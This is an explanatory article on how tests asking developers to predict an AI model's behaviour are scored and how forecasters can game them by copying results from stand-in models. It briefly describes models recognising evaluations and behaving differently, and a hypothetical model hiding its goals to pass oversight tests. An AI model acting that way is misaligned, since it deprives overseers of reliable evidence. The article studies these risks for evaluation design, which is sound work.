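# Proxy-Model Simulation in Tests That Ask Developers to Predict How an AI Model Generalises

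## How a prediction test works and how it is scored

A prediction test asks a forecaster to predict, before seeing the results, how an artificial intelligence (AI) model, called the target model, will behave on a set of trials. The forecaster may be a person, a team or another AI system. An administrator sets the test, enforces its rules and scores the forecasts. *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Alan Chan's April 2024 post on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed such tests as a check on developers who want to release a new model. A developer who cannot predict what the model will do in a fresh set of trials probably cannot predict what it will do after release. The test's weakness is that a forecaster who understands little can sometimes score well through proxy simulation, which means copying the answers from a stand-in, such as a smaller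 model trained in the same way.

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer. Most current general-purpose models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. A number called a weight gives the strength of each connection. In training, the model processes an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, separates pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, from post-training, which refines the result. Fine-tuning, a type of post-training, is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. A checkpoint is a copy of the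 weights that the developer saved during training. Compute is the computing power these processes use.

An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can give useful instructions for building a weapon or whether it rates job applications differently by gender. Generalisation concerns how far the results carry over to other situations. In the textbook sense, a model generalises well if it gives correct answers on new examples drawn from the same source as its training data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) contrasts this with success on problems unlike any the system was given during development. In prediction tests, generalisation refers more broadly to how a model behaves outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it, whether that behaviour is correct, harmful or odd.

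### Why test the forecaster as well as the model

A successful evaluation establishes the minimum a model can do, such as finding a certain class of software vulnerability. But as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out, it is not clear how much of a capability seen in one context will appear in another. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) traces this gap to three features of ordinary safety evaluations. The tests cover too few situations, they over-represent prompts chosen because they provoke failures, and models sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

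Developers can't test everything, because users try a wider variety of things than any laboratory can. Chan gives two examples. Users found ways around GPT-4's safeguards shortly after its release. Some time after GPT-3 came out, people discovered that prompting it to write out its reasoning step by step made it markedly better at numerous tasks, which no evaluation before release had shown. Developers therefore have to extrapolate from tested cases to untested ones, and a prediction test measures how well they do that.

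A further argument concerns models that try to deceive their testers. In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (March 2023), AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that catching such a model through its behaviour means outwitting a capable adversary, which he suspected could be harder than training a model that does not deceive in the first place. He wanted evaluations to examine whether developers understand what sort of model they got and why. He considered prediction as a way to measure that understanding but doubted it would work, partly because a developer could just train a similar model and watch what it does.

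### Chan's procedure

Chan works through a hypothetical licensing regime in which developers of certain high-risk models need a regulator's approval before release. Existing law is looser. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires some providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, but *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that Article 55 offers little guidance on what such an evaluation should contain.

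The developer first submits a model and the results of its own tests, called the initial evaluations. The regulator, acting as administrator, uses these to build a second set, called the test evaluations, which covers a wider range of tasks within the same category. If the initial evaluations tested whether the model could help make certain chemical weapons, the test evaluations might cover different ones or include tools the model lacked before, such as web search.

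The regulator then places the developer's staff in a controlled, monitored environment where they cannot run the test evaluations on the model. They receive a description of each test, which must be detailed because small changes in set-up can change a result. For example, *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (2026), which also deals with predicting evaluation outcomes, treats one model as two separate cases when it is run under two reasoning settings or in two pieces of testing software. For each test, the staff give a yes-or-no prediction of whether the model will succeed at the task. They may base their predictions on scaling laws, which are fitted relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and compute, or on an explanation of how the model works.

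After the developer submits its forecasts, either the regulator or the developer runs the test evaluations, and the regulator compares the forecasts with the results. If the developer runs the evaluations, the regulator has to make sure that nobody adjusts the results to match the forecasts.

A score close to chance, which Chan puts at about 50% for yes/no questions, would be evidence that the developer poorly understands how the model generalises. The regulator could then ask for more evaluations, require closer monitoring after release, or block release or further training until the developer does better on a later prediction test. The choice could depend on how much harm the model might do, but Chan leaves open which response would be appropriate. A good score would be evidence of the developer's judgement but not direct evidence that the model is safe, since a developer might predict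 with perfect accuracy that a model will help people to build weapons.

Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it because it can lead to a harmful release, so a regulator might want to penalise underestimates more heavily. But developers would then have a reason to overestimate everything. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each forecast as well as the forecast itself, or looking for developers who consistently overestimate over several tests.

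He is not sure that a prediction test is worth the effort. A developer that doubts its evaluations could instead run a wider range of them without forecasting the results. If they all suggest that the model is safe, the developer could perhaps trust them even if some individual results were surprising. This seems right wherever further tests are easy to run and resemble real use. The argument is weaker where a model can recognise a test, or where nobody can stage the situation that matters. Even there, a prediction test helps only if skill at forecasting the model's behaviour in situations developers can stage carries over to situations they cannot.

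His other doubt is that accuracy may vary too little, between forecasters or between models, for individual scores to mean much. If nobody can predict evaluation results, one study could show that, and testing each developer would be pointless. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of over 5,000 questions, each asking whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would significantly increase a given failing, such as flattering the user. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, leading AI models given the questions without special training scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and a purpose-built forecasting system scored 0.80. These results show that forecasters can differ considerably, but the forecasters were all AI systems or statistical models, so the results are little evidence of how much one developer's staff would differ from another's.

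### Scoring the forecasts

Yes/no answers throw information away, because a forecaster who is 51% sure and one who is 99% sure give the same reply. An administrator can ask for probabilities instead and score them with the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to case i, and yᵢ is 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p has an expected score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when p equals q, so forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

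Suppose a model refused direct requests to write a fraudulent email during its initial evaluations. The administrator describes five variations of this request and asks the developers for the probability that the model will comply with each.

| Test evaluation | Forecast | Did the model comply? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same request in different words | 0.1 | No (0) | 0.01 |
| The model can search the web | 0.2 | No (0) | 0.04 |
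| The request is in Welsh | 0.3 | No (0) | 0.09 |
| The user spreads the request over ten messages | 0.6 | Yes (1) | 0.16 |
| The user claims to run security training | 0.7 | No (0) | 0.49 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.79, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.158. More than half of the total comes from the last row, where the forecaster was fairly confident and wrong.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only ranking. It is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a random case that happened than to a random case that did not. Here only one of the five cases happened, and its forecast of 0.6 is higher than three of the other four, so the AUROC is 0.75. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that rescaling the forecasts without changing their order leaves the AUROC unchanged. Halving all five forecasts would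 keep it at 0.75 but change the Brier score to about 0.13.

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the cases given a 70% probability should happen. Five forecasts are far too few to check this. Calibration is also a poor goal by itself. Someone who answered 0.2 to all five questions would be perfectly calibrated on this set, since one case in five happened, but their answers would not help anyone decide which variation to worry about. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that calibration can penalise useful forecasting.

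That dull forecaster is still needed as a comparison. The score of 0.158 looks much better than the 0.25 of a constant 0.5. But the base rate, meaning the share of cases in which the behaviour occurs, was one in five, and a constant forecast of 0.2 scores 0.16. All the forecaster's thinking about Welsh and web search bought an improvement of 0.002. Yes/no scoring hides this completely. Counting anything above 0.5 as a yes, the forecaster got four out of five right, and so would someone who wrote "no" five times. (The constant 0.2 has the benefit of hindsight. A real administrator would have to estimate the base rate from earlier tests.)

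The same thing happens in larger tests. In Chen and colleagues' test set, the failing emerged in about 22% of cases, so always answering "no" is right about 78% of the time, which would look like insight against Chan's benchmark of 50%. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on a resampled set in which the failing emerged in half the cases. By the formula above, a constant forecast of 0.22 would have a Brier score of about 0.17 on the original set. Their purpose-built system did better, scoring 0.134. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working from the same four numerical signals as that system, ranked the cases almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score was 0.206, worse than the constant forecast's. An administrator would need both measures to see that GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases by risk fairly well but estimated their probabilities poorly.

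For a new version of an existing model, the natural baseline is a forecast that the previous version's rates will stay the same. Williams and colleagues forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 after release, and froze the forecasts before looking at the results. Their method was closer than this baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 where the rate had stayed roughly the same.

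Chan proposes comparing the developer's predictions with those of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and training compute. A developer that predicts worse than this group probably does not understand its model well. However, ranking forecasters against each other can reward overconfidence. If many of the test evaluations depend on a single uncertainty, a forecaster who bets everything on one outcome will do badly half the time. Paleka and colleagues point out that this forecaster is still more likely to come first than one who reports honest probabilities. Requiring forecasters to beat the base rate by a fixed margin encourages this gamble less.

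### The forecaster must not run the test

None of these measures can distinguish a forecaster who worked out the answer from one who looked it up. A developer that ran the five email tests beforehand could submit five near-certain forecasts and score close to zero without knowing why the model complied with one request and refused the others. Chan expects developers to be most tempted to do this when a regulator is testing them, and less tempted when they are testing themselves to find out how much to trust their own evaluations.

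He therefore requires the administrator to stop the forecaster from running the test evaluations and reporting the results. He suggests limiting what forecasters know and what they can do, including how much compute they may use, but says the limits must not be so strict that even a well-understood model becomes impossible to predict. A monitored room can keep the developer's staff away from the target model while they write their forecasts. But the developer may also have earlier checkpoints of that model, smaller models from the same family, and the data and code to train another.

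## What it means to run the test through a stand-in

Any of these can serve as a proxy model, meaning a cheaper or already available model that the forecaster observes in place of the target. In proxy simulation, the forecaster observes what a proxy does on the test, or on something close to it, and reports that result as the forecast, either unchanged or after a fixed adjustment, such as adding five percentage points because the target is larger. Looking at a small model for other reasons doesn't count as proxy simulation. Someone who knew nothing about either model could make the same forecast from the proxy's results. The proxy baseline is the score they would get by copying the best available proxy.

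Suppose the target complies with 30% of the harmful requests in a test. The forecaster hasn't seen the requests, so they write similar ones and put them to a smaller model, which complies with 24%. Their forecast of 24% is six points too low, and the error has two parts:

target on test − proxy on substitute test = (target on test − proxy on test) + (proxy on test − proxy on substitute test)

If the smaller model would have complied with 20% of the real requests, changing the model introduced a ten-point error, and changing the questions offset four points of it. Because the two errors can cancel, an accurate forecast doesn't show that either substitution was sound.

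### Hubinger's objection and Turner's rule

Hubinger raised the problem in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*. He saw some appeal in prediction tests, because people eventually want to predict how models generalise, including whether a model will turn on its operators. But he wrote that if he could use any method, he could "just train another similar model and see what it does", which would add nothing to his understanding. He also mentioned the easier option of becoming good at predicting web text, since language models learn by doing the same.

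A correct forecast is useful up to a point, whatever its source. If a close copy of the target helps people to write fraudulent emails, that is worth knowing before release. But developers can only test a copy in situations they can stage, so it is little help in predicting what the target will do in others. In a follow-up comment, Hubinger argued that good average performance over a narrow range of cases is little evidence about the worst failures in the real world. This objection seems to apply especially to forecasts copied from a proxy, since the forecaster has no reason to expect the proxy to match the target outside those cases.

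Three months later Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, proposed a much stricter test in *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Turner wanted developers to predict these probabilities without running the model. Given the opening "In the year 2042, humans finally", they might predict that the next token will be "unlocked" with probability 0.04 and "achieved" with probability 0.015. A government would supply hundreds of new, varied prompts for each attempt and set a limit on the average error, measured in the logarithms of the probabilities. For instance, predicting 0.02 when the model gives 0.04 is an error of about 0.69 in natural logarithms.

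Turner added a rule that developers may not use any AI whose outputs they can't also predict to this standard. This blocks Hubinger's similar model, because a developer who wants to consult a smaller copy must first predict that copy's outputs, and can use a still smaller one to do so only if they can predict that one too. Turner thought that probably no one could predict even a two-layer language model with 6.3 million weights without serious effort and a research breakthrough. If so, the rule excludes practically every language model as a helper, including one that an honest researcher trains to check an idea.

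The helper rule also has a gap, which Turner raised when Hubinger objected to the proposal by quoting his own earlier argument. Turner replied that the rule seemed to deal with the similar model, but he thought that understanding several systems generally doesn't mean understanding what they do in combination. One commenter gave an extreme case. A neural network consists largely of matrix multiplications and a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Anyone who has memorised the weights can predict a single multiplication, and anyone can predict the simple function, so each operation could qualify as a helper, even though chaining these operations in the right order produces the network itself. Turner wasn't worried by this case, and his exchange with Hubinger already contained the fix, which is to require developers to predict the output of the combined system as well as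 of each part.

Another commenter worried that developers could instead fit the target to the stand-in. They could train a toy model that they understand, then nudge the target's outputs towards it until it predicts them well enough to pass the test. Turner doubted that the crudest version, in which the toy model uses statistics about pairs of adjacent words, would work without badly harming the target's performance.

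Hubinger's main counterexample, which needed no copy of the target, was a highly capable model that secretly has other goals and predicts web text only because that serves them for now. The best way to forecast such a model is to assume that it predicts web text perfectly. A developer with a good enough text predictor could therefore pass Turner's test and still have no warning of what the model would do once it detected a chance to act on its goals. Turner replied that precise probabilities probably reveal something about a model's internal workings, though he was unsure how much. He conceded that many different algorithms might fit a couple of hundred predictions within the test's tolerance. He suggested also asking developers to predict the effects of altering the model's internal activity, which would take more than knowledge of web text.

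On 26 June 2023 Turner withdrew the claim that passing his test would be enough to justify releasing a powerful model, but kept the test as one of several. On 26 March 2024 he added that he no longer endorsed the proposal, because he had realised that he didn't believe in deceptive alignment, the idea that a model might behave well in training while hiding other goals. His reason concerns the danger he had wanted to guard against, not whether the helper rule stops proxy simulation.

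### How close is the stand-in?

Stand-ins differ in how much they share with the target. The table gives a rough order, closest first.

| Stand-in | What it shares with the target | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same weights | Everything the model learned | Settings, tools and surrounding software |
| The same starting weights | The model from which training began | The effects of the later training |
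| An earlier checkpoint | The same training run up to that point | Whatever the model learned afterwards |
| A smaller copy on the same recipe | Data and training methods | Abilities and habits that depend on size |
| Another model family | Broadly similar methods, some of the same public data | Design, most data, post-training |
| Published results | Scores on related tests | Almost anything, including how the testers ran the test |

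If the stand-in has the same weights as the target and gets the same questions under the same conditions, the developer is simply running the test. Other stand-ins can be ranked only approximately by how closely they resemble the target. For example, a checkpoint from the day before training ended would usually resemble it more than a separate run from the same starting weights would.

The middle rungs already have working examples. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) presents a method for predicting the side effects of fine-tuning from the model before it is fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues describe inserting an averaged summary of the planned training data into that model as it runs. In the Panda task, the method forecast that one model would show a hidden behaviour 23.2% of the time after fine-tuning. The true figure was 63.4%, so the forecast had the right direction but was far too low. For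 the checkpoint rung, *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) found that no AI forecaster of unfinished runs beat a stand-in that just repeats the last recorded value across all the paper's data sources. The AI forecasters predicted gains where results stayed flat.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) give indirect evidence for the ordering in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained a "teacher" model to favour an animal, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" on those numbers to see whether the preference carried over. Among small Pythia models, it clearly did in 97% of runs when teacher and student had begun as the same model, 47% when they had the same starting weights but had seen their training data in a different order, and 14% when they had different architectures. In the OLMo family, sharing the training data (48%) helped more than sharing the starting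 weights (37%). The experiment measured how easily one model influences another, not how well one predicts the other, but the results suggest that no single order will hold for every family.

An administrator can't rely on models' labels either. Tang and colleagues found that a set of publicly released models was supposed to have been trained from different random starting weights but wasn't, and they had to retrain two models themselves.

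In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) strengthened one trait at a time, such as cooperation or a tendency to claim sentience, in three models and measured the effect on 23 other traits. They then compared ways of predicting these side effects when the trait was strengthened by fine-tuning on example answers. On a scale where 1 means the predicted and actual rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated, doing the same fine-tuning to the other models scored 0.71. Instructing the same model to display the trait scored 0.58, and training it with a different method, based on rewards, scored 0.42. The same training on a different model was therefore a better predictor than different training on the same model. However, the average effect of all the other fine-tuning runs on the same model also scored 0.58, so much of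 the predictable change had little to do with the trait being strengthened. The study covers only three models and one run per combination, so the exact order of these predictors may not hold.

Distance may also matter less as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer, or with the same base architecture, tend to make the same mistakes, as the table would suggest. But it also reports that accurate models tend to make the same mistakes as each other. If that continues, a rival company's best model could become a good stand-in.

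### Stand-ins for the questions

A forecaster can replace the test instead of the model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the public scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and predicted the missing scores. They first merged near-duplicates, such as one model under two settings or two versions of one benchmark, because otherwise one score would nearly reveal another and the task would have been "trivially easy". These near-duplicates are stand-ins for the model or the test.

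Some methods go further and choose a few questions to represent a whole benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe one that keeps 3% of the questions across six benchmarks while preserving the overall conclusions. A forecaster with even brief access to the target could use such a subset to get most of a test's result without running the full test.

The two kinds of substitution need different safeguards. A forecaster without access to the target can still test a proxy, and one who has access can get around secret questions by guessing them and running the guesses on the target. Chan's procedure itself supplies a substitute, because it gives the forecaster the target's results on related initial evaluations. If the test evaluations are too similar, the forecaster can copy those results, so the administrator has to choose test evaluations different enough that predicting the results takes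 some judgement.

Forecasters can also work with no stand-in of either kind. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave AI forecasters only a written description of a benchmark, with its name removed, and asked them to predict what GPT-4 or GPT-4o would score out of 100. For results published in 2025, GPT-5's forecasts were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23 for guessing the overall average every time. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students in the field were off by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average on the same questions. Forecasting from a description therefore works a little, but these errors leave plenty of room for a decent proxy to do better.

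### Leaked answers, memorised questions and real experiments

Proxy simulation is easy to confuse with two other ways a test can go wrong. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies the ways a model's score can mislead according to which safeguard each one gets past. The same approach works for forecasters' scores.

A leak occurs when the target's actual results reach the forecaster. The remedy is to seal the results or, better, to collect the forecasts before anyone runs the test. Leaks can be subtle when the forecaster is an AI with a search engine. Paleka and colleagues describe a search limited to earlier dates that still returned an article on how the US Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the events of 6 January 2021.

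Memorisation happens when the target has met the test questions in its training data. This changes the result that the forecaster has to predict, and someone who knows about it can fairly take it into account. The remedy is to write new questions. (A proxy trained on the same data may have memorised the same questions, in which case copying it will work until the questions change.)

New questions do not prevent proxy simulation, even if nobody knows the target's results. A forecaster who can read the questions can still put them to a proxy model.

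Using a small model to test a stated hypothesis differs from copying its behaviour, because the hypothesis can support a forecast that contradicts the nearest proxy. Suppose a forecaster thinks that models comply with requests like the fraudulent email request in Welsh when their safety training contained few refusals in that language. They train some small models with Breton refusals and some without, and the results support the hypothesis. They then learn that the target's training included many Welsh refusals, while its smaller sibling's did not. The sibling complies with the Welsh request, but the forecaster uses the hypothesis to predict that the target will refuse.

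Having a hypothesis doesn't make a forecast accurate. Hunter and colleagues had Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5.5 forecast side effects from several stated theories, such as the theory that traits would move together as they do in human personality. The forecasts scored between 0.21 and 0.35, far below the 0.71 from copying other models. Human psychology suggests that training a model to be cooperative should not make it more willing to help with harmful requests, but it did in all three models. A forecaster who copied would have been right about this without knowing why, while one who reasoned from psychology would have been wrong. For now, an administrator who rewards only accuracy will often reward forecasters who copy.

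### Three hard cases

The definition depends on how the forecaster arrived at the number, and people will disagree about where it applies. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders apply their scheme to 29 documents. The median agreement was 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and most of the disagreements were about when a category applied. People applying a rule against proxy simulation would probably have similar disagreements.

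Some forecasters will have run similar experiments before the test. A forecaster who looks up an old result and reports it is using proxy simulation, even if the experiment was run a year ago. If the experiments instead left them with a general view of how such models behave, and they apply it to a case unlike any they ran, they are using ordinary expertise. Most real forecasters will be somewhere between the two, so it would help to ask them about a case where the old result and the general view predict different outcomes. Limits on what they may run during the test don't affect either kind of knowledge, because they acquired it beforehand.

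A forecaster might instead consult an AI trained on thousands of past runs, in which case the answer depends on what those runs were. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts how well fine-tuning will go by combining a description of the dataset with measurements from a short, standardised probe. The researchers studied it across more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of one model. The probe works partly as a stand-in, since it takes little compute and the system observes it in place of the full training run. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a forecaster on a particular model's past behaviour. The forecaster still outperformed two leading general-purpose AI models on a held-out type of question from a familiar dataset, but for entirely new datasets the researchers adapted it with up to about 600 steps of further training. It therefore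 seems to use a mixture of general rules and local observation.

Chen and colleagues' purpose-built system is further from simulation. It learned from 2,336 past cases and was tested on new models and new datasets, so it had no result to copy. (Another method in the same study, which shows the forecaster how weaker models behaved after the same fine-tuning, is much closer to proxy simulation.) The purpose-built system would still fail Turner's rule. Its last step is a formula with four inputs, which anyone could work out by hand, but two of those inputs come from one large language model reading the dataset and another scoring it, and nobody can predict those models to Turner's standard. A person who passes on the system's forecasts has shown only that the system is good, so the credit for the score, and any understanding it is evidence of, belongs to the system.

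The last forecaster uses a small model only to check a theory. If they first wrote down the theory and its forecast for the target, this is not proxy simulation, and honest research depends on experiments like it. If the small model's behaviour contradicts the theory, the forecaster may revise the theory and work out what the new version implies for the target, or they may drop it and report what the small model did. The second choice is proxy simulation, even though the experiment was the same and the forecaster began with good intentions. An outsider may not be able to tell which choice the forecaster made unless the forecaster recorded what they expected and why they changed their mind.

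## Smaller copies trained from scratch

Developers routinely train smaller copies of a model they plan to build, because the full run costs too much to repeat. They use the copies to choose training data and settings, and to estimate how good the large model will be. A forecaster with a series of copies of increasing size, called a ladder, can measure a trend across them and extend it to the size of the target.

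Loss usually gives the smoothest trend. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large sample of text, so a lower loss means better predictions. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, describe the most popular formula for it, which dates from 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The forecaster trains small models with different values of N and D, fits the five constants (E, A, B, α and β) to their losses, then puts the target's N and D into the formula. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data. The other two terms are power laws, so multiplying N or D by ten always shrinks its term by the same proportion.

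A prediction test is more likely to ask about performance on a task, which takes a second step. The forecaster measures each small model's loss on the task's correct answers, extrapolates this task loss with the same kind of formula, and converts the result into accuracy using an S-shaped curve fitted to the small models:

accuracy = g + (1 − g) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here g is the accuracy of guessing, L₀ is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between guessing and perfect, and k sets how steeply accuracy rises as loss falls.

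### A worked extrapolation

Suppose a forecaster trains three small models with 1, 100 and 10,000 units of compute, increasing weights and data together so that compute can stand for both. Their losses on the correct answers to a four-option test are 3.4, 2.6 and 2.2. The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.8, and the second lowers it by 0.4. Under a power law, each further hundredfold increase halves the improvement, so a target model trained with 1,000,000 units should have a loss of 2.0, and the loss can never fall below 1.8. The fitted formula is L = 1.8 + 1.6 × C^(−0.15), where L is the loss and C is compute.

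Guessing gets a quarter of the questions right, so g is 0.25. If a curve with k = 5 and L₀ = 2.1 fits the small models' accuracies, the forecast accuracy for the target is 71.7%.

| Compute | Task loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 25.1% |
| 100 | 2.6 | 30.7% |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 53.3% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.0 | 71.7% |

Small errors in the loss of a small model grow into larger errors in the predicted accuracy. If the third model had a loss of 2.25 instead of 2.20, perhaps because of the random order of its training data, the forecast loss would be about 2.10, and the same curve would give an accuracy of 63%, nine points lower. If the forecaster trained only the first two models, they would have little basis for choosing a curve, since one of the two does no better than guessing.

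### Forecasts of loss

In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of the compute. It disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data, so outsiders could not repeat the exercise. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes a version that outsiders could repeat. Its ladder has 16 small models, with four sizes up to 1.3 billion weights and four amounts of data for each size. The targets were two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, that had the same design and mix of data as the ladder. Training all 16 small models took less than 1% of the compute used for the two targets.

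A more recent forecast was made for Delphi, a family of open models. Delphi's makers predicted the final loss of the largest model, which has 25 billion weights, and recorded the prediction before the result was known. It was accurate to within 0.2%, according to the description of one of the smaller models, Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*. The prediction was based on small runs that used 300 times less compute than the large one.

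The formula alone doesn't guarantee this accuracy. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several forecasts for Delphi's seven largest runs. The Delphi team's own forecast was off by 0.018 on average, in natural-logarithm units, while a plain fit of the standard formula to the 81 smaller runs was off by 0.149. An error of 0.149 means misjudging the typical probability the model gives the correct token by about 16%. A machine-learning method that corrected the formula using details of each run's set-up reduced the error to 0.009, but its forecast, unlike the team's, was made after the large runs had finished.

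Mlodozeniec and Frei show why the fitting matters so much. They fitted the five constants to four published ladders in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the small runs at least as well. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in each ladder. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder. Part of this gap arose because the usual method had not found the best fit. But in an artificial dataset, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold.

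These factors are compatible with Delphi's success because loss curves flatten out. In the worked example, reaching a loss of 1.97 takes about three times as much compute as reaching 2.00, so two forecasts could differ threefold in compute but by only 0.03 in loss. An administrator therefore sets a much easier question by asking for a model's loss than by asking how large a model must be to cross some threshold.

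### Rankings of training data

Developers often want to know only which of several datasets is best, so they train a small model on each and use the winning dataset for the large run. *DataDecide* (2025) tests this practice with 25 datasets and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights. Small models predicted the rankings on MMLU and ARC, two sets of exam-style questions, with little compute. Rankings on HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday description, took much more compute to predict. Rankings on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, were hard to predict at every size.

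Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trace such differences to two properties of a benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score, across models of similar compute

noise = standard deviation / average, across the last few checkpoints of one model

If 25 small models score between 30% and 36%, with an average of 33%, the signal is 0.18. If each model's score also varies by about 1.1 points from one checkpoint to the next, the noise is 0.033 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 5.5. The benchmark can separate the best dataset from the worst, but two datasets a point apart could easily swap places. Across the benchmarks that Heineman and colleagues examined, this ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in how often small models' scores ranked pairs of datasets correctly. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted that accuracy well.

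They also tried replacing each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, a measure of loss on the correct answers. The table gives some of their results. The middle columns show how often models with 150 million weights ranked a pair of datasets in the same order as models with 1 billion weights; chance would give 50%. The last two columns show the error in forecasting a 13-billion-weight model from a ladder, as a share of the true value.

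| Benchmark | Pairs ranked correctly, usual score | Pairs ranked correctly, bits per byte | Forecast error, usual score | Forecast error, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science) | 93.0% | 93.0% | 5.3% | 0.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 89.0% | 92.0% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 74.3% | 95.3% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 59.7% | 61.7% | 7.6% | 27.8% |
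| Minerva MATH (mathematics) | 51.0% | 90.0% | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 46.0% | 76.7% | 38.6% | 5.9% |

Using the usual scores, the small models were no better than chance at ranking datasets for mathematics. Using bits per byte instead improved the rankings on 90% of the 30 benchmarks and the forecasts on 73%. However, the small models' bits per byte predict the large model's bits per byte, so if the administrator asks about correct answers, the forecaster still has to convert the predicted bits per byte into a prediction about correct answers.

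A larger study suggests that small runs can also mislead because of how developers train them. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared 23 datasets that differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. They completed over 20,000 training runs, with models of 70 million to 1 billion weights from three families. Experimenters usually train every small model with the same settings, to be fair to each dataset. But the team training the large model will tune the settings to its chosen dataset, so Wang and colleagues did the same for their large models.

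The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, was the setting that mattered most. At standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the small models' ordering of the datasets and the large model's was below 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match. At much lower rates, it rose above 0.92 for all three families. Choosing a dataset from the top of the small models' ranking at standard rates could leave the large model with a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset would have given. In one case, slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the order of a dataset and a version of it with more duplicates removed.

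A simplified calculation explains the reversal. If η is the learning rate, one step of training changes the loss on the test text by roughly

change in loss ≈ −aη + bη²

where a measures how closely the dataset's lessons match the test text and b measures how much the step overshoots. Suppose one dataset has a = 1.0 and b = 3, and another has a = 0.9 and b = 1. At η = 0.01 the first lowers the loss by 0.0097 and the second by 0.0089, so the first looks better. At η = 0.1 the reductions are 0.07 and 0.08, and the second looks better. With a very low learning rate the overshoot almost disappears, leaving mainly the match between the dataset and the text. Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple type of model and recommend rates ten to a hundred times lower than usual.

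This remedy is of limited use to someone trying to pass a prediction test. A model trained this gently probably learns far less than a normal model of the same size, so its answers would be a poor substitute for the target's. It can help a developer choose a dataset even if it doesn't show what a model trained on that dataset will do. The largest models in the study were also small by current standards, because Wang and colleagues had to train each one many times.

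### Scores on tasks

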